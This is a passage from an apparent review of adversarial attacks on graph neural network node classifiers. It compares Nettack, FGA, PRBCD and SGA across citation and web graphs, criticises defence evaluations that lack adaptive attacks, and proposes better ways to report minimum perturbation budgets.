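On the three citation graphs in the table, where most links join nodes of the same class, Nettack was the strongest attack on undefended classifiers, with an average rank of about 1.6 out of seven, compared with 3.1 for FGA. PRBCD did well against GCNs, which resemble its surrogate, but worse against other classifiers. On two web graphs where links mostly join different classes, FGA came first with an average rank of 1.92, while Nettack averaged 5.48, worse than the simple baseline at 2.33. On arXiv, only SGA, PRBCD and the baseline finished within the 120-hour limit, and SGA won every comparison.

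Small differences in these rankings mean little, because most of the gaps between the published attacks on Cora are smaller than the spread in the results. The paper gives spreads of about 0.04 for the GCN results in the table, which almost certainly means four percentage points. For measuring minimum budgets, an attack's average performance also matters less than which attack succeeds at each node. If any attack flips a node with one change, that node's minimum budget is 1, so the lowest budget found by any attack gives the best upper bound.

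Tuning the classifier under attack also changed the results. Many earlier studies attacked models with fixed settings, whereas an operator would normally choose the settings that work best on validation data. Ngo and colleagues tuned both the victims and the surrogates in this way. The tuned models were generally easier to attack on Cora and Citeseer. For example, SGA's misclassification rate against GIN classifiers differed by 15.27% on average between tuned and fixed settings. On Pubmed, tuning sometimes made the models more robust. A minimum budget measured on one trained model may therefore not hold for another model of the same type.

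### Attacks that ignore the defence

Defences reduced Nettack's average misclassification rate from 49.1% to 32.2% under evasion, and from 53.6% to 23.6% under poisoning. These figures may overstate how well the defences work, because most of the attacks weren't designed to get around them. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022), Mujkanovic and colleagues had already warned that research on graphs was repeating a mistake from image classification, where many defences looked strong only because nobody had tested them with adaptive attacks, which take the defence's own mechanism into account. Zhang and colleagues' results with JacGCN, described earlier, show how much difference an adaptive attack can make.

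Ngo and colleagues don't fully address the problem. They adapted one attack, PRBCD, by optimising it directly against the defended model, which made only a marginal difference. They left out attacks built specifically to bypass each defence, arguing that real attackers may not know which defence they face. This is reasonable for a study of typical attackers, but the omission is serious for measuring a minimum budget, which depends on the best possible attack.

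The baseline's results suggest that the other attacks are far from optimal against defended models. It changes links at nodes selected by their degree and features, without using gradients or a surrogate. Yet it had the highest misclassification rate in 19 of 45 defended evasion tests on the citation graphs. Against a defence called GRAND, it won 26 of 30 comparisons. The optimised attacks probably make many changes that cause errors in the surrogate but have little effect on the defended model.

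A minimum budget can also be high simply because the classifier ignores links. On Chameleon, one of the web graphs, GNNGuard removed every link, and no attack flipped any target. A classifier that ignores links has an infinite minimum budget for link changes, but it also loses whatever accuracy the links provided. Reports of a defence's robustness should therefore include its accuracy on the unchanged graph.

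### Reporting the results

Average budget alone can make a better attack look worse. Suppose two attacks can each make up to ten changes per target on the same ten targets, two of which the classifier already gets wrong. The first attack flips six of the other eight, using 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 changes. The second finds the same six perturbations and also flips a seventh target with nine changes, so its average over flipped targets is 3 changes, compared with 2 for the first.

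| | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified from the start | 2 | 2 |
| Flipped, out of 8 | 6 (75%) | 7 (88%) |
| More than 10 changes needed | 2 | 1 |
| Total budget of the successes | 12 | 21 |
| Average budget of the successes | 2 | 3 |
| Median budget of all 8 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The second attack is at least as good on every target, but its average is higher because it succeeded on a harder one. Researchers should therefore report the success rate with the total and median budget. Totals can be compared fairly only when both attacks flip the same targets.

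Failures should stay in the results as "more than 10". Leaving them out makes the classifier look easier to fool, and counting them as exactly 10 records failed attacks as successful. The median can include them without giving them an exact value, because only their rank matters. If more than half the targets survive, the median is "more than 10".

Nodes that the classifier gets wrong before any attack should be counted separately. Including them as zeros would lower the first attack's median from 2.5 to 1.5, although the attack did nothing to them. They belong in a plot of accuracy against budget, where they determine the accuracy at zero changes. For the first attack, accuracy starts at 80%, falls to 50% at one change, 40% at two, 30% at three and 20% at four, and stays at 20% up to ten changes.

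This curve is an upper bound on accuracy under the best attack on each node. If a certificate exists for the same model and permitted changes, plotting the certified accuracy on the same axes adds a lower bound, and the gap between the curves shows how uncertain the measurement is at each budget. Publishing each node's budget and degree would also let other researchers replace individual values when a stronger attack finds a smaller budget.
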